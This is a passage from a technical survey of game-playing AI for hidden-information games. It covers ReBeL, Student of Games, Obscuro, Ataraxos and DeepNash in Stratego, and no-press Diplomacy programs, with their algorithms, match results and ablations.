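DeepStack's value network learned from randomly generated situations, an approach the ReBeL paper compares to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. ReBeL instead learns from situations that arise when it plays itself. It builds a subgame a few actions deep, solves it with CFR and uses its value network to score the states where the look-ahead stops. The values it calculates for the start of the subgame become training examples for the network. ReBeL then moves to one of the states where the look-ahead stopped and repeats the process until the game ends.

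The designers compared training on random beliefs with training through self-play in a shortened hold'em, where both players automatically check or call in the first two betting rounds. The network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. The self-play network reached about the same exploitability as 125 rounds of CFR on the whole game, which is within the range of 100 to 1,000 rounds that top poker programs typically use.

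Against a real opponent, ReBeL has no access to the other player's policy, so it cannot compute the true public belief state. Solving from an assumed state would be unsafe, because an opponent who foresaw the program's reply could exploit it. ReBeL avoids this by stopping CFR after a random number of iterations and acting on the policies from the last one. The policy from any one iteration may be unbalanced, but the average over all possible stopping points is close to an equilibrium, and the opponent does not know which iteration was picked.

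ReBeL beat Dong Kim, the most successful of Libratus's four opponents, by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29, with a standard error of about 78, so the two results are too noisy to show which program is stronger. The comparison is clearer against the older program Baby Tartanian8, which Libratus, the specialised program, beat by 63 mbb per hand and ReBeL beat by 9. ReBeL also learned Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. With one six-sided die per player, the game is small enough to run CFR on all of it, which gave an exploitability of 0.002, compared with 0.024 for ReBeL.

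ReBeL still used a little poker knowledge, such as a list of typical bet sizes. Generating its training data took up to 128 machines with eight graphics chips each, whereas Pluribus had computed its blueprint on one server.

### Student of Games: one algorithm for four games

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to games that need much deeper look-ahead. ReBeL searches to a fixed depth, while Student of Games starts with a small tree and alternates between running CFR on it and adding new states where play seems most likely to lead. It adds one promising move at a time in chess and Go, where a single best move is enough, but adds all available actions in games with hidden information, because the best policy may mix several of them.

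The fourth game, along with chess, Go and hold'em, was Scotland Yard. One player secretly moves a fugitive around a map of London, and detectives try to catch him within 24 rounds. They see what transport he uses but learn his location only in certain rounds.

| Game | Specialised opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero | 172 Elo points weaker |
| Go | AlphaZero | 1,169 Elo points weaker |
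| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | Slumbot | won by 7 mbb per hand |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot | won 55 per cent of games |

A deficit of 172 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, means an expected score of about 27 per cent, so Student of Games was a serious opponent for AlphaZero in chess. It was much weaker in Go, winning only 2 of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero that searched half as much as the one in the table. Schmid and colleagues still put its Go at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional. They suspect that AlphaZero's search is more efficient when nothing is hidden. Student of Games goes back over its whole tree in every round of CFR, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of rounds.

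In poker, ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45 mbb, and Supremus, a specialised program that improved on DeepStack's design, had beaten it by 176. The Scotland Yard result is the best of the four, since Student of Games won while examining far fewer positions than PimBot. But PimBot's strength is uncertain, because its main credential was winning 34 of 50 games against the program in a Nintendo console game. Schmid and colleagues reported no matches against people in any of the four games. Their results show that one algorithm can play very different games well, but that it is considerably weaker than good specialised programs where those exist.

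### Why the method stops at small amounts of hidden information

A public belief state has to include a probability for every private state a player could be in. For two hold'em players, that means 2 × 1,326 = 2,652 numbers, which a neural network handles easily. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so no computer could store the list, let alone calculate a policy for each entry.

Faster computers would not help much, because the search divides its effort among all these possibilities although the player is in only one of them. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* that in a game with no public information, searching from a public belief state would mean solving the entire game. They propose spending all the computation on the decision the player faces. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, their search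 did as well as or better than methods that use public belief states, and took about a hundredth of the time. Ataraxos later used a similar search in Stratego.

An older shortcut is to draw a few possible positions at random, search each one as if everything were visible, and average the results. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) describes two known faults of this method. The search can choose a different action in each position, although the real player cannot tell the positions apart. It also ignores what the opponent does not know. In the bluffing game, a caller who could see the bettor's card would call every bluff, so a program that searched this way would never bluff. *MAPLE* reduces the first fault by combining the sampled positions in a single search tree. Against the same opponents, this raised the win rate from 59 to 88 per cent in Phantom Go, a form of Go in which players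 cannot see their opponent's stones.

### Obscuro: searching from a sample

Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm first described in June 2025, also samples positions but accounts for the opponent's uncertainty. It plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king, often with an attack the opponent did not see coming.

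The number of positions that a player considers possible can jump from hundreds to millions and back within a few moves, but listing them is usually manageable. The difficulty is common knowledge: what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. Suppose the true position is A, but White cannot rule out B. In B, Black could not rule out C, and in C, White could not rule out D. Sound search has to include the whole chain, because a player's best move in one position depends on what the other player would do in the next. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each reached after two moves by both sides, that seem unrelated but are linked by a chain of nine steps.

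One of these chains can connect about 4 × 10¹⁸ positions, compared with 1.6 million in heads-up hold'em. This happens, for example, when the pawns are locked together and each side moves its other pieces around behind them. Each player then has about 2 × 10⁹ possible arrangements and can't see the other's, so all the combinations belong to the same chain.

Obscuro cuts the chain short. It keeps the positions it considers possible, and those that the opponent would consider possible if one of them were real. It ignores everything further along. Each turn then proceeds as follows:

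1. Obscuro updates its full list of possible positions, which had 17,264 entries on average in one test.
2. It keeps the relevant part of its search tree from the previous turn. If this contains fewer than 256 of the possible positions, it draws more from the list at random. In these new positions it assumes for the moment that the opponent sees everything.
3. It runs a form of CFR on the tree while adding new positions, much as Student of Games does. The chess engine Stockfish scores each new position as if both players could see the whole board.
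4. When time runs out, it plays the most probable move or chooses at random among up to three. It randomises only if its new policy appears to guarantee at least the result it expected before the search.

With five seconds per move, the tree grows to about a million nodes and looks nearly 11 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves.

Neither the cut nor the Stockfish scores are sound in theory. A position that Obscuro ignores may matter to the decision, and Stockfish's scores do not depend on what the players know. But Obscuro still bluffs successfully. In one game, it captured with a bishop on a square it knew the opponent was defending. The opponent could not safely recapture, because an unseen queen might have been protecting the bishop.

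### Obscuro's matches

| Opponent | Games | Won–drawn–lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program, the best until then | 1,000 | 834–33–133 | 85% |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97–0–3 | 97% |
| The top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 16–0–4 | 80% |

Obscuro played the human matches on an ordinary desktop computer, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Zhang and Sandholm left out 17 games against the lower-rated players, for reasons such as lost connections and opponents losing on purpose. Even if Obscuro had lost all 17, it would have scored 83 per cent.

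The top-ranked player had a night to study the first ten games before playing the other ten. Obscuro's score of 16 out of 20 would be unlikely between equal players (p = 0.012), but a 95 per cent interval for its true score runs from 56 to 94 per cent. It is fair to call Obscuro superhuman at this fast form of the game, though the evidence comes from games against a single top player. Fog of War chess also has a much smaller competitive scene than poker or ordinary chess, with about 19,000 active players on its main website in April 2025.

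Zhang and Sandholm also ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to measure how much it contributed. Full Obscuro scored 70 per cent against a version that randomised its moves more freely, and 58 per cent against one that did not revise its own policy in positions it had ruled out but its opponent might still consider possible. Replacing Stockfish with a crude formula that counted material and visible squares had the largest effect, with full Obscuro scoring 82 per cent against the weakened version. That version still scored 55 per cent against the 2021 program, so the new search was itself an improvement. But much of Obscuro's strength comes from an engine built for ordinary chess, and few other hidden-information games have a comparable engine to draw on.

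Obscuro also still has to list every position it considers possible. This works in Fog of War chess because players keep scouting and the list rarely grows beyond a million positions, but it would not work in Stratego.

### Learning a smaller game

*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) presents LAMIR, a program that learns from sample games to predict what follows from each pair of moves, so it can search without knowing the rules. To shorten the list of information sets in each public situation, LAMIR also learns to sort them into a fixed number of groups, and then runs CFR on the groups. Poker researchers had long grouped similar hands in this way, but with methods designed for poker.

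The main test was a version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes and see who won each bid but not the other player's card. In the largest games, more than 10¹⁸ states can be consistent with the public information. LAMIR won 54 to 80 per cent of games against a program that was trained by self-play and did not search. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) had introduced a method that searches only where the subgame is small enough. That method won just 52 per cent in one of these games, probably because it could hardly ever search.

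LAMIR therefore eases the limit, but grouping makes the program lose distinctions it made earlier, and CFR's guarantee then no longer holds in games such as Stratego and Fog of War chess. The search tree also grows with the square of the number of groups. Kubíček and Lisý did not test LAMIR against people or the best specialised programs.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program that chooses its move without building a subgame. It draws possible positions from a trained network, plays them out and briefly retrains its policy before it moves. A regularization penalty with weight η keeps the new policy near the old one. If the old policy's exploitability is ε and the largest payoff is *R*, retraining over the whole game leaves exploitability at no more than ε + *R*√(4ε/η). This guarantee is weak unless the old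 policy is already very good. With *R* = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.64. The guarantee also does not carry over to the full game when the program retrains only for the current situation. In practice the method worked much better than the bound suggests, and in Battleship it won more than 80 per cent of games against an opponent that did no such retraining.

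## Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

Stratego hides far more information than poker or Fog of War chess, so neither public belief states nor Obscuro's list of possible positions is practical. DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, used no search and learned entirely through self-play. It played well but lost to most of the top human players it faced. In 2025 Ataraxos, built by a small group of university researchers, beat the most successful player in the game's history with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It combines self-play with a search that doesn't need a list of possible positions.

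### The game

Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them on a 10-by-10 board. Eight squares are lakes that no piece can enter. The players then take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces and remove the lower-ranking one, or both if the ranks are equal. Bombs and the Flag cannot move. A Bomb defeats every attacker except a Miner, and the low-ranking Spy beats the top-ranking Marshal if the Spy attacks. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

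Stratego games often last hundreds of moves, and a piece's identity can stay hidden for most of them. In *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) put the number of possible starting positions at 10⁶⁶ and the size of the game tree at 10⁵³⁵, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

Information is worth losing pieces for in such a game. In one example, DeepNash lost a Major and a Colonel, both high-ranking pieces, while locating five of the opponent's strongest pieces. It was well behind in material but estimated its winning chances at 70 per cent, and it went on to win. In another game, it chased a Colonel with a hidden Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The opponent mistook the Scout for the Marshal, tried to ambush it with the Spy, and lost the Spy.

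### DeepNash: rewards tied to a reference policy

CFR copes with the cycles of self-play by averaging all its past policies. This is awkward for a neural network, whose past policies exist only as thousands of old copies of the network. DeepNash's learning method, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), instead tries to make the current policy settle down. It repeats three steps:

1. It fixes a reference policy and changes the rewards. Suppose a player takes an action that has probability *p* under the player's current policy and *r* under the reference. The player then pays the opponent α ln(*p*/*r*), where α sets the strength of the penalty. If *p* is smaller than *r*, the opponent pays.
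2. It trains by self-play under the changed rewards until the policies reach a fixed point, where they stop changing.
3. It makes the policy at the fixed point the new reference.

The average penalty is α times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the current policy's probability distribution is from the reference's. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that the changed game is still zero-sum, since each player's penalty is added to the other's reward. The penalty turns the cycle into a spiral that ends at the fixed point.

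The bluffing game with a pot of 1 and a bet of 2 shows why the reference has to move. In equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with 66.7 per cent of losing cards. Suppose the bettor always bets winning cards, α is 0.1, and the first reference policy chooses between the remaining options with equal probability. Training then settles at bluffing with 62.5 per cent of losing cards, because the penalty pulls the policy towards one half. With this policy as the new reference, training settles at 66.9 per cent, and repeating the step gives 66.8. The penalty still applies, but it no longer distorts the policy once the reference is itself an equilibrium.

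In DeepNash, a neural network learns the policy, so training can only approximate these fixed points. During a game, the program picks its moves directly from the network, without explicitly estimating what the opponent's pieces are.

### DeepNash against people

DeepNash won more than 97 per cent of its games against the best earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played people on the website Gravon and won 42 of the 50 games that counted (84 per cent). Perolat and colleagues describe its opponents as top experts and report that DeepNash ranked in the site's all-time top three. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on DeepNash, expected it to do very well if it could enter the human world championship.

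The Gravon result was weaker evidence than it looked. Sokota and colleagues, who built Ataraxos, report that most players had left Gravon by then, and that only 25 people appear in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program or taking part in an official test, so they had little reason to look for a program's typical weaknesses and could not know that a trick that worked once was safe to try again.

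This criticism comes from a rival team, but DeepNash's next appearance, at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, supports it. DeepNash was an expert player but not superhuman. It won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it, including Pim Niemeijer, who later played Ataraxos.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced the learning rule behind Ataraxos, *magnetic mirror descent*. R-NaD changes the rewards of the game, whereas this rule restrains each change of policy. Let *q* be the estimated value of each action, π the current policy and ρ a fixed policy called the magnet. The new policy π′ is the one that maximises

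(average *q* under π′) − α · KL(π′, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π′, π)

The term with α pulls the policy towards the magnet. The last term limits how far one update can move the policy, and a larger step size η allows a larger move.

With two actions, the rule reduces to simple arithmetic. Let *L* be the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first action over the second, *M* the same quantity for the magnet, and *d* the amount by which the first action is worth more. Then

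new *L* = (*L* + αη*M* + η*d*) / (1 + αη)

In the earlier bluffing game with a bet of 2, a bettor might bluff with 80 per cent of losing cards while the caller calls half of all bets. A bluff is equally likely to win 1 or lose 2, so it is worth −0.5, while checking is worth 0. This gives *d* = −0.5. The odds of bluffing are 4 to 1, so *L* = 1.386. A magnet that bluffs half the time has *M* = 0. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, the new *L* is (1.386 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 0.806, so the bettor now bluffs with 69 per cent of losing cards. With η = 10, the new *L* would be (1.386 − 5) / 2 = −1.807, and the bettor would bluff with 14 per cent. A player who switched straight to the best counter would never bluff.

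The policy stops changing when *L* = *M* + *d*/α. Each player then favours the better action, and more strongly when its advantage is larger, but never plays it all the time. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium, and it approaches a Nash equilibrium as α shrinks. The table gives the fixed points for an even-handed magnet, with the bettor again betting every winning card.

| α | Losing cards bluffed | Bets called | Bettor's exploitability |
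|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 39.3% | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 31.6% | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 66.3% | 33.1% | 0.002 |
| Nash equilibrium | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 |

Starting with a tiny α would make learning very slow, because a weaker magnet requires smaller steps. When both players update at once, the policies spiral in towards the fixed point only if the steps are small enough. Near the fixed point in this game, the step size η has to stay below about 0.72 when α is 0.1, and below about 0.075 when α is 0.01. With no magnet, the policies spiral outwards at any step size. Sokota and colleagues prove that in games where each player makes one simultaneous choice, the rule converges exponentially fast if η is no larger than a fixed multiple of α. It therefore makes sense to begin with a strong magnet and large steps, and to reduce both during training.

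When α and η shrank in this way, the rule did about as well as CFR or better in small test games, though an improved version of CFR did better still. In Leduc, a miniature form of poker, the rule needed fewer than 1,000 rounds to reach an exploitability that a precursor of R-NaD had reached after 200,000. But according to *NashDreamer*, there is no known proof that the rule converges when the magnet's strength changes during training, so the case for using it in a game as large as Stratego is empirical.

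### Training Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues announced Ataraxos in November 2025 in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. Their 2026 revision, retitled *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, also covers three other games.

Two neural networks learn Stratego from scratch, without human games. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, row by row, so that each placement can depend on the earlier ones. It learns only from game results. The move network takes the visible position, the last 32 moves and a record of which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others. It outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and for a win, a draw and a loss (the value function). Both networks are small by current standards, with 12.6 million and 14.7 million parameters.

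In each round of training, the program plays about 5 million moves on 16 graphics processors. For each move, it compares the result it predicted beforehand with its later predictions, or with the actual result if the game has ended. It trains the move network only on the quarter of moves with the largest differences in either direction. This made each round about 2.5 times faster and, unexpectedly, the network learned more per game. Sokota and colleagues write that the effect deserves further study.

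The magnet for the move network picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. Over roughly 42,000 rounds, the magnet's weight falls from 0.05 to about 0.002, mostly in the early rounds. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, falls by a similar factor, from 0.0001 to 0.000005. Three further limits, including a KL penalty like the last term of the rule above, prevent sudden changes of policy.

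The program never reached its full strength when the researchers weakened the magnet too slowly. If they weakened it too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, but its play lost its randomness. It then had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit.

### Search as one more training update

After this training, a third network, with 57 million parameters, learns to predict the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. This belief network trains on games that the finished program plays against itself, where those identities are known. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can produce complete, plausible arrangements without listing all 10³³ possibilities.

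Before each move, Ataraxos then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a sample of possible arrangements from the belief network. With 25 legal moves, for example, it draws about 40.
2. It tries every legal move in every sampled arrangement and lets the move network play both sides until 40 moves have passed, for about 1,000 continuations in total.
3. It averages the value function's estimates at the end of these continuations, which gives a value for each legal move.
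4. It applies one update of magnetic mirror descent to its policy for this decision and picks a move at random from the result.

The update uses a weight of 0.002 for the magnet and 0.02 for staying near the move network. Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B. The move network gives A a probability of 10 per cent, so *L* = −2.197, and the magnet gives them equal probability. The search estimates that A is worth 0.02 more than B, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The new *L* is (0.02 − 0.02 × 2.197) / 0.022 = −1.09, so Ataraxos plays A 25 per cent of the time. If the difference in value were 0.1, it would play A 93 per cent of the time.

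This step is much larger than the ones the program takes in training. The program can take it because the values are based on many more continuations and the update changes only this decision.

Sokota and colleagues call such a search *update-equivalent*. With enough samples, it gives the same probabilities in that information set as one more round of the learning rule would, so it improves the policy whenever another round of training would. Unlike a search from a public belief state, it uses all its computation on the current decision.

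They prove that in fully cooperative games, a closely related update rule without a magnet never lowers the expected score if the updates are small enough. For games between opponents, they offer only experiments. In two small games with almost no public information, a search with just ten sampled positions reduced the approximate exploitability of a program that plays randomly from 74 to 50 in one game and from 78 to 50 in the other, on a scale of 0 to 100.

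The method has two limits in Stratego. It imitates a single update, so beyond some point extra computing time brings no further improvement. The belief network also assumes, much as Pluribus did in poker, that the opponent has set up and moved as Ataraxos would have, so its guesses can be worse against an opponent with unusual habits. To reduce this risk, the researchers randomly disabled parts of the network during training, a standard technique for helping a network cope with unfamiliar input.

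### What each part contributed

The researchers measured the strength of the search in Elo points, with these results:

| Version | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Full search, as used against Niemeijer | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| 10 moves deep, 200 continuations | 2169 | 2153–2186 |
| No magnet | 2174 | 2138–2215 |
| Beliefs that assume a randomly playing opponent | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
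| No penalty for leaving the move network | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

The full search adds 123 points, giving an expected score of about 67 per cent against the move network alone. Most of Ataraxos's strength therefore comes from training. The magnet and the belief network seem to help during search, but their intervals overlap with the full version's.

The penalty for leaving the move network matters far more. Without it, the program is much weaker with search than with no search at all. In the two-move example, with only the magnet's weight of 0.002, a lead of 0.02 makes *L* equal to 10, and the program plays A almost every time. It then acts on tiny differences that depend on quirks of its own move network and may not matter against another player.

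Ablations of the training run support the same conclusion. Keeping the learning rate or the magnet's weight constant materially affected the program's strength, as did training on all moves. When the researchers replaced the learned setups with random ones, the program improved much less over time. They did not adjust the other settings after removing a part, so these tests show how much the finished design depends on each part. A design built without that part from the start might have lost less strength.

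### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer shares the record for most world championships, with four. He has also won 15 Dutch championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks on Strategus, the main site for online Stratego. Each player had 15 minutes per game plus 3 seconds per move. Ataraxos averaged about 1.26 seconds per move on one graphics processor.

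Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so he could study its habits between games and reuse anything that worked. He won one game, drew four and lost 15, and earned $1,300. If draws count as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85 per cent. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, says margins between top players are normally very small, because everyone has to take risks with hidden pieces.

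If the two players were equally strong, the program would do as well as 15–1 or better, leaving out draws, in about one in 3,900 matches (p = 0.00026). Assuming the games were independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for Ataraxos's true score against Niemeijer is 72 to 98 per cent. They were not independent, because Niemeijer was learning as he played, but that should have helped him in the later games and so is unlikely to explain the program's lead. Twenty games are too few to measure the advantage precisely, but enough to show that it was large.

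The games against Niemeijer are weaker evidence about other players, since someone with a different style might have done better. At the 2025 Stratego World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. The field was mixed and the games were informal, so the score is not comparable with the one against Niemeijer, but many playing styles failed against the program.

Twenty games also can't establish that Ataraxos is hard to exploit. Niemeijer had little time to test ideas and no access to its move probabilities, which local best response had used to show that the poker programs were exploitable. He would probably have missed a weakness that takes 100 games to find. Longer series are feasible. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports 256 games against one of the two strongest humans at that game.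 The evidence supports calling Ataraxos superhuman at Stratego under online time limits, but doesn't establish how exploitable it is.

Players noticed that Ataraxos puts strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and often hides its Flag in a back corner, which humans consider hard to defend. Opponents can learn little about its pieces from how it moves them. It saves its Scouts for late in the game, and it avoids some common bluffs but tries others that people consider too risky. When it is losing, it stalls and harasses the opponent in ways that some players find rude.

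### The cost of training

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for self-play training | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100s for 1 week |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000, including the belief network |
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |

TPUs are Google's AI chips, and H100s are Nvidia graphics processors. The belief network took another four days on four H100s. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the compute for Ataraxos's self-play training cost roughly 1/500 as much as DeepNash's. The ratio is approximate because one of DeepNash's designers supplied its training time and chip type from memory. The cost estimates for both systems leave out salaries and earlier experiments.

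Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it comes from Ataraxos learning from at least 100 times fewer examples. Faster chips, smaller networks and better code account for the remaining single-digit factor. Part of that factor came from a simulator the researchers wrote to run entirely on graphics processors, with a target speed of 10 million board updates per second.

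The Ataraxos researchers asked DeepMind for a match against DeepNash, which would have been a useful check, and offered to build whatever was needed. DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Ataraxos won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each of five older programs, and DeepNash had done about as well against its own set. These results can't replace a direct match, because the two programs fared very differently against leading humans.

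### Barrage Stratego, dou dizhu and Hanabi

Barrage Stratego gives each player only eight pieces. Games are shorter and riskier, so the researchers arranged series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time world champion in this variant.

| Opponent | Version of Ataraxos | Won–lost–drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked 4th | without search | 29–17–4 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked 3rd | without search | 36–12–2 |
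| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | without search | 26–21–3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | with search | 31–14–5 |

The first series against Niemeijer could easily have been luck. The second is more convincing (p ≈ 0.01), especially because he had already played 50 games against the same setup network. Over all four series, the lead is far too large to be due to chance. These 200 games also make it less likely that the classic match was a fluke, since the two programs share a design.

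Some training details differ between Barrage and classic Stratego. In Barrage, the learning rate for the move network stayed constant, and the weight on the magnet never fell below 0.006, three times its final value in classic Stratego. This fits the rule that larger steps need a stronger magnet, but the researchers still had to find a suitable schedule for each game.

Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, tries to get rid of all their cards before either of two allied peasants does. A player may have a very large number of card combinations to choose from on a turn, so Ataraxos builds its play in small steps and searches at each one. Over 10,000 deals, with the programs swapping roles, it beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.199 points, with a standard error of 0.015. Without search, it still won by an average of 0.152 points. The researchers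 report no matches against people.

Hanabi is fully cooperative. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints, while together they build stacks of cards worth up to 25 points. The earlier work on update-equivalent search had averaged 24.62 points with two players. Ataraxos set new records for every group size, and search helped most in the largest group:

| Players | Average score without search | Average score with search | Perfect games without search | Perfect games with search |
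|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

Training each Hanabi policy took two days on a single graphics processor. Regularization declined by only about a fifth during training, perhaps because partners with a common goal do not keep changing strategies to counter each other, as a bettor and a caller do. Every player was a copy of the same program, so the scores do not show how well Ataraxos would play Hanabi with people.

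## Diplomacy without messages: planning around how people play

Ataraxos played Hanabi only with copies of itself, but a Diplomacy program has to find partners among six other players, each of whom also wants to win. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers worked mainly on *no-press* Diplomacy, in which players send no messages and can communicate only through their moves. The strongest program from this work, Diplodocus, ranked first in a tournament with 62 people. It relied on human games throughout, because an earlier program that learned only by playing itself was a poor ally.

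### The rules

Seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) compete for control of Europe on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Each power starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. Every spring and autumn, all players write an order for each of their units, then reveal their orders at the same time. At the end of the year, a power takes over any centre it occupies, then builds or disbands units to match its new total.

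A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a defender. Support adds the strength of one unit, so if an army in Marseille supports an army moving from Paris to Burgundy, the attack has a strength of two. The support fails if someone attacks Marseille.

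Players can also support units of other powers, which makes alliances valuable. A power with four units and several neighbours rarely has enough to attack one neighbour while guarding against the rest. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) call cooperation almost essential for victory, even though only one player can win.

In no-press games, players communicate through their orders. A player who supports a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking is proposing an alliance. Some versions of the game also accept impossible orders, which players use as signals. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) gives the example of Russia offering to support an English army in Paris that moves to London. This move is impossible, but Russia can use the order to suggest that France attack England.

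If nobody reaches 18 centres, the remaining players can agree to a draw. Researchers usually score a draw by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the players' squares. Four survivors with 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres would get 33, 33, 21 and 12 per cent. An outright winner gets 100 per cent, and seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

All pieces are visible, so the only hidden information is what the other players are about to order. But a unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from. A program can't list them all, let alone calculate an equilibrium over them.

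### DipNet: copying people

Paquette and colleagues avoided this problem by training a neural network, DipNet, to predict human orders. They collected 156,468 games, about 33,000 of them no-press. The network takes the position and the orders from the previous movement phase, which help show who is allied with whom, and chooses orders one unit at a time. Given the player's real orders for the earlier units, it predicted 61 per cent of individual orders correctly. It predicted 23.5 per cent of complete sets of orders correctly. One DipNet playing against six copies of Albert, the best rule-based program, won 29 per cent of games outright, compared with 6 per cent for one Albert against six DipNets.

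The researchers then trained DipNet further through self-play, and its cooperation got worse. They counted how often a program supported another power's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. After self-play, support for other powers rose from 7.4 to 9.1 per cent of all support orders, but the share of that support that was effective fell from 10.2 to 5.3 per cent. Effective support for other powers therefore fell by about a third, from 0.75 to 0.48 per cent of all support orders.

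*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) had more success with self-play that started from human games and limited how far the program drifted from them. Most versions scored between 20 and 27 per cent against six copies of DipNet.

### SearchBot: looking one turn ahead

SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built at Facebook, added search to imitation. It starts with a blueprint, a network like DipNet trained only on the orders of players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot runs regret matching on the blueprint's most probable sets of orders for each power, usually five sets for every unit the power has. It values a combination of orders by simulating two or three more movement phases, using the blueprint to play all seven powers, and estimating the final scores from the resulting position.

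Regret matching is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with seven players, but it raised the score against six copies of DipNet from 20 per cent for the blueprint alone to 51 per cent for SearchBot. In 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, SearchBot scored 26.6 per cent, with a standard error of 3.2, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players.

Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, to look for weaknesses. In 35 games against six copies of each program, they scored 39.1 per cent against DipNet, 22.5 against the blueprint and 5.7 against SearchBot. Neither expert found an easy way to beat SearchBot, but that doesn't mean it is hard to exploit, since a program trained to beat a weaker imitation of it scored at least 42 per cent. A lone human may also be at a disadvantage against six identical programs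 because the copies cooperate well with one another.

### DORA: no human games at all

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) removed the human data. Its program, DORA, starts with random networks and plays itself. On each turn, one network proposes candidate orders, a second estimates the value of the positions they lead to, and regret matching uses those values to find an approximate equilibrium among the candidates. Both networks then learn from the equilibrium.

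Good orders that the first network would never propose are hard to find. In one position, exactly two sets of Austrian orders could dislodge a crucial French unit, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries. DORA therefore takes candidates that already look good, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds the best variations to its list.

The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, which uses the same map and the same kinds of orders. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA scored 87 per cent against them over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. It was superhuman, but a program trained specifically to exploit it beat it 90.5 per cent of the time.

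With seven players, the result depended on who else was at the table.

| One player | Six copies of | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Program that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

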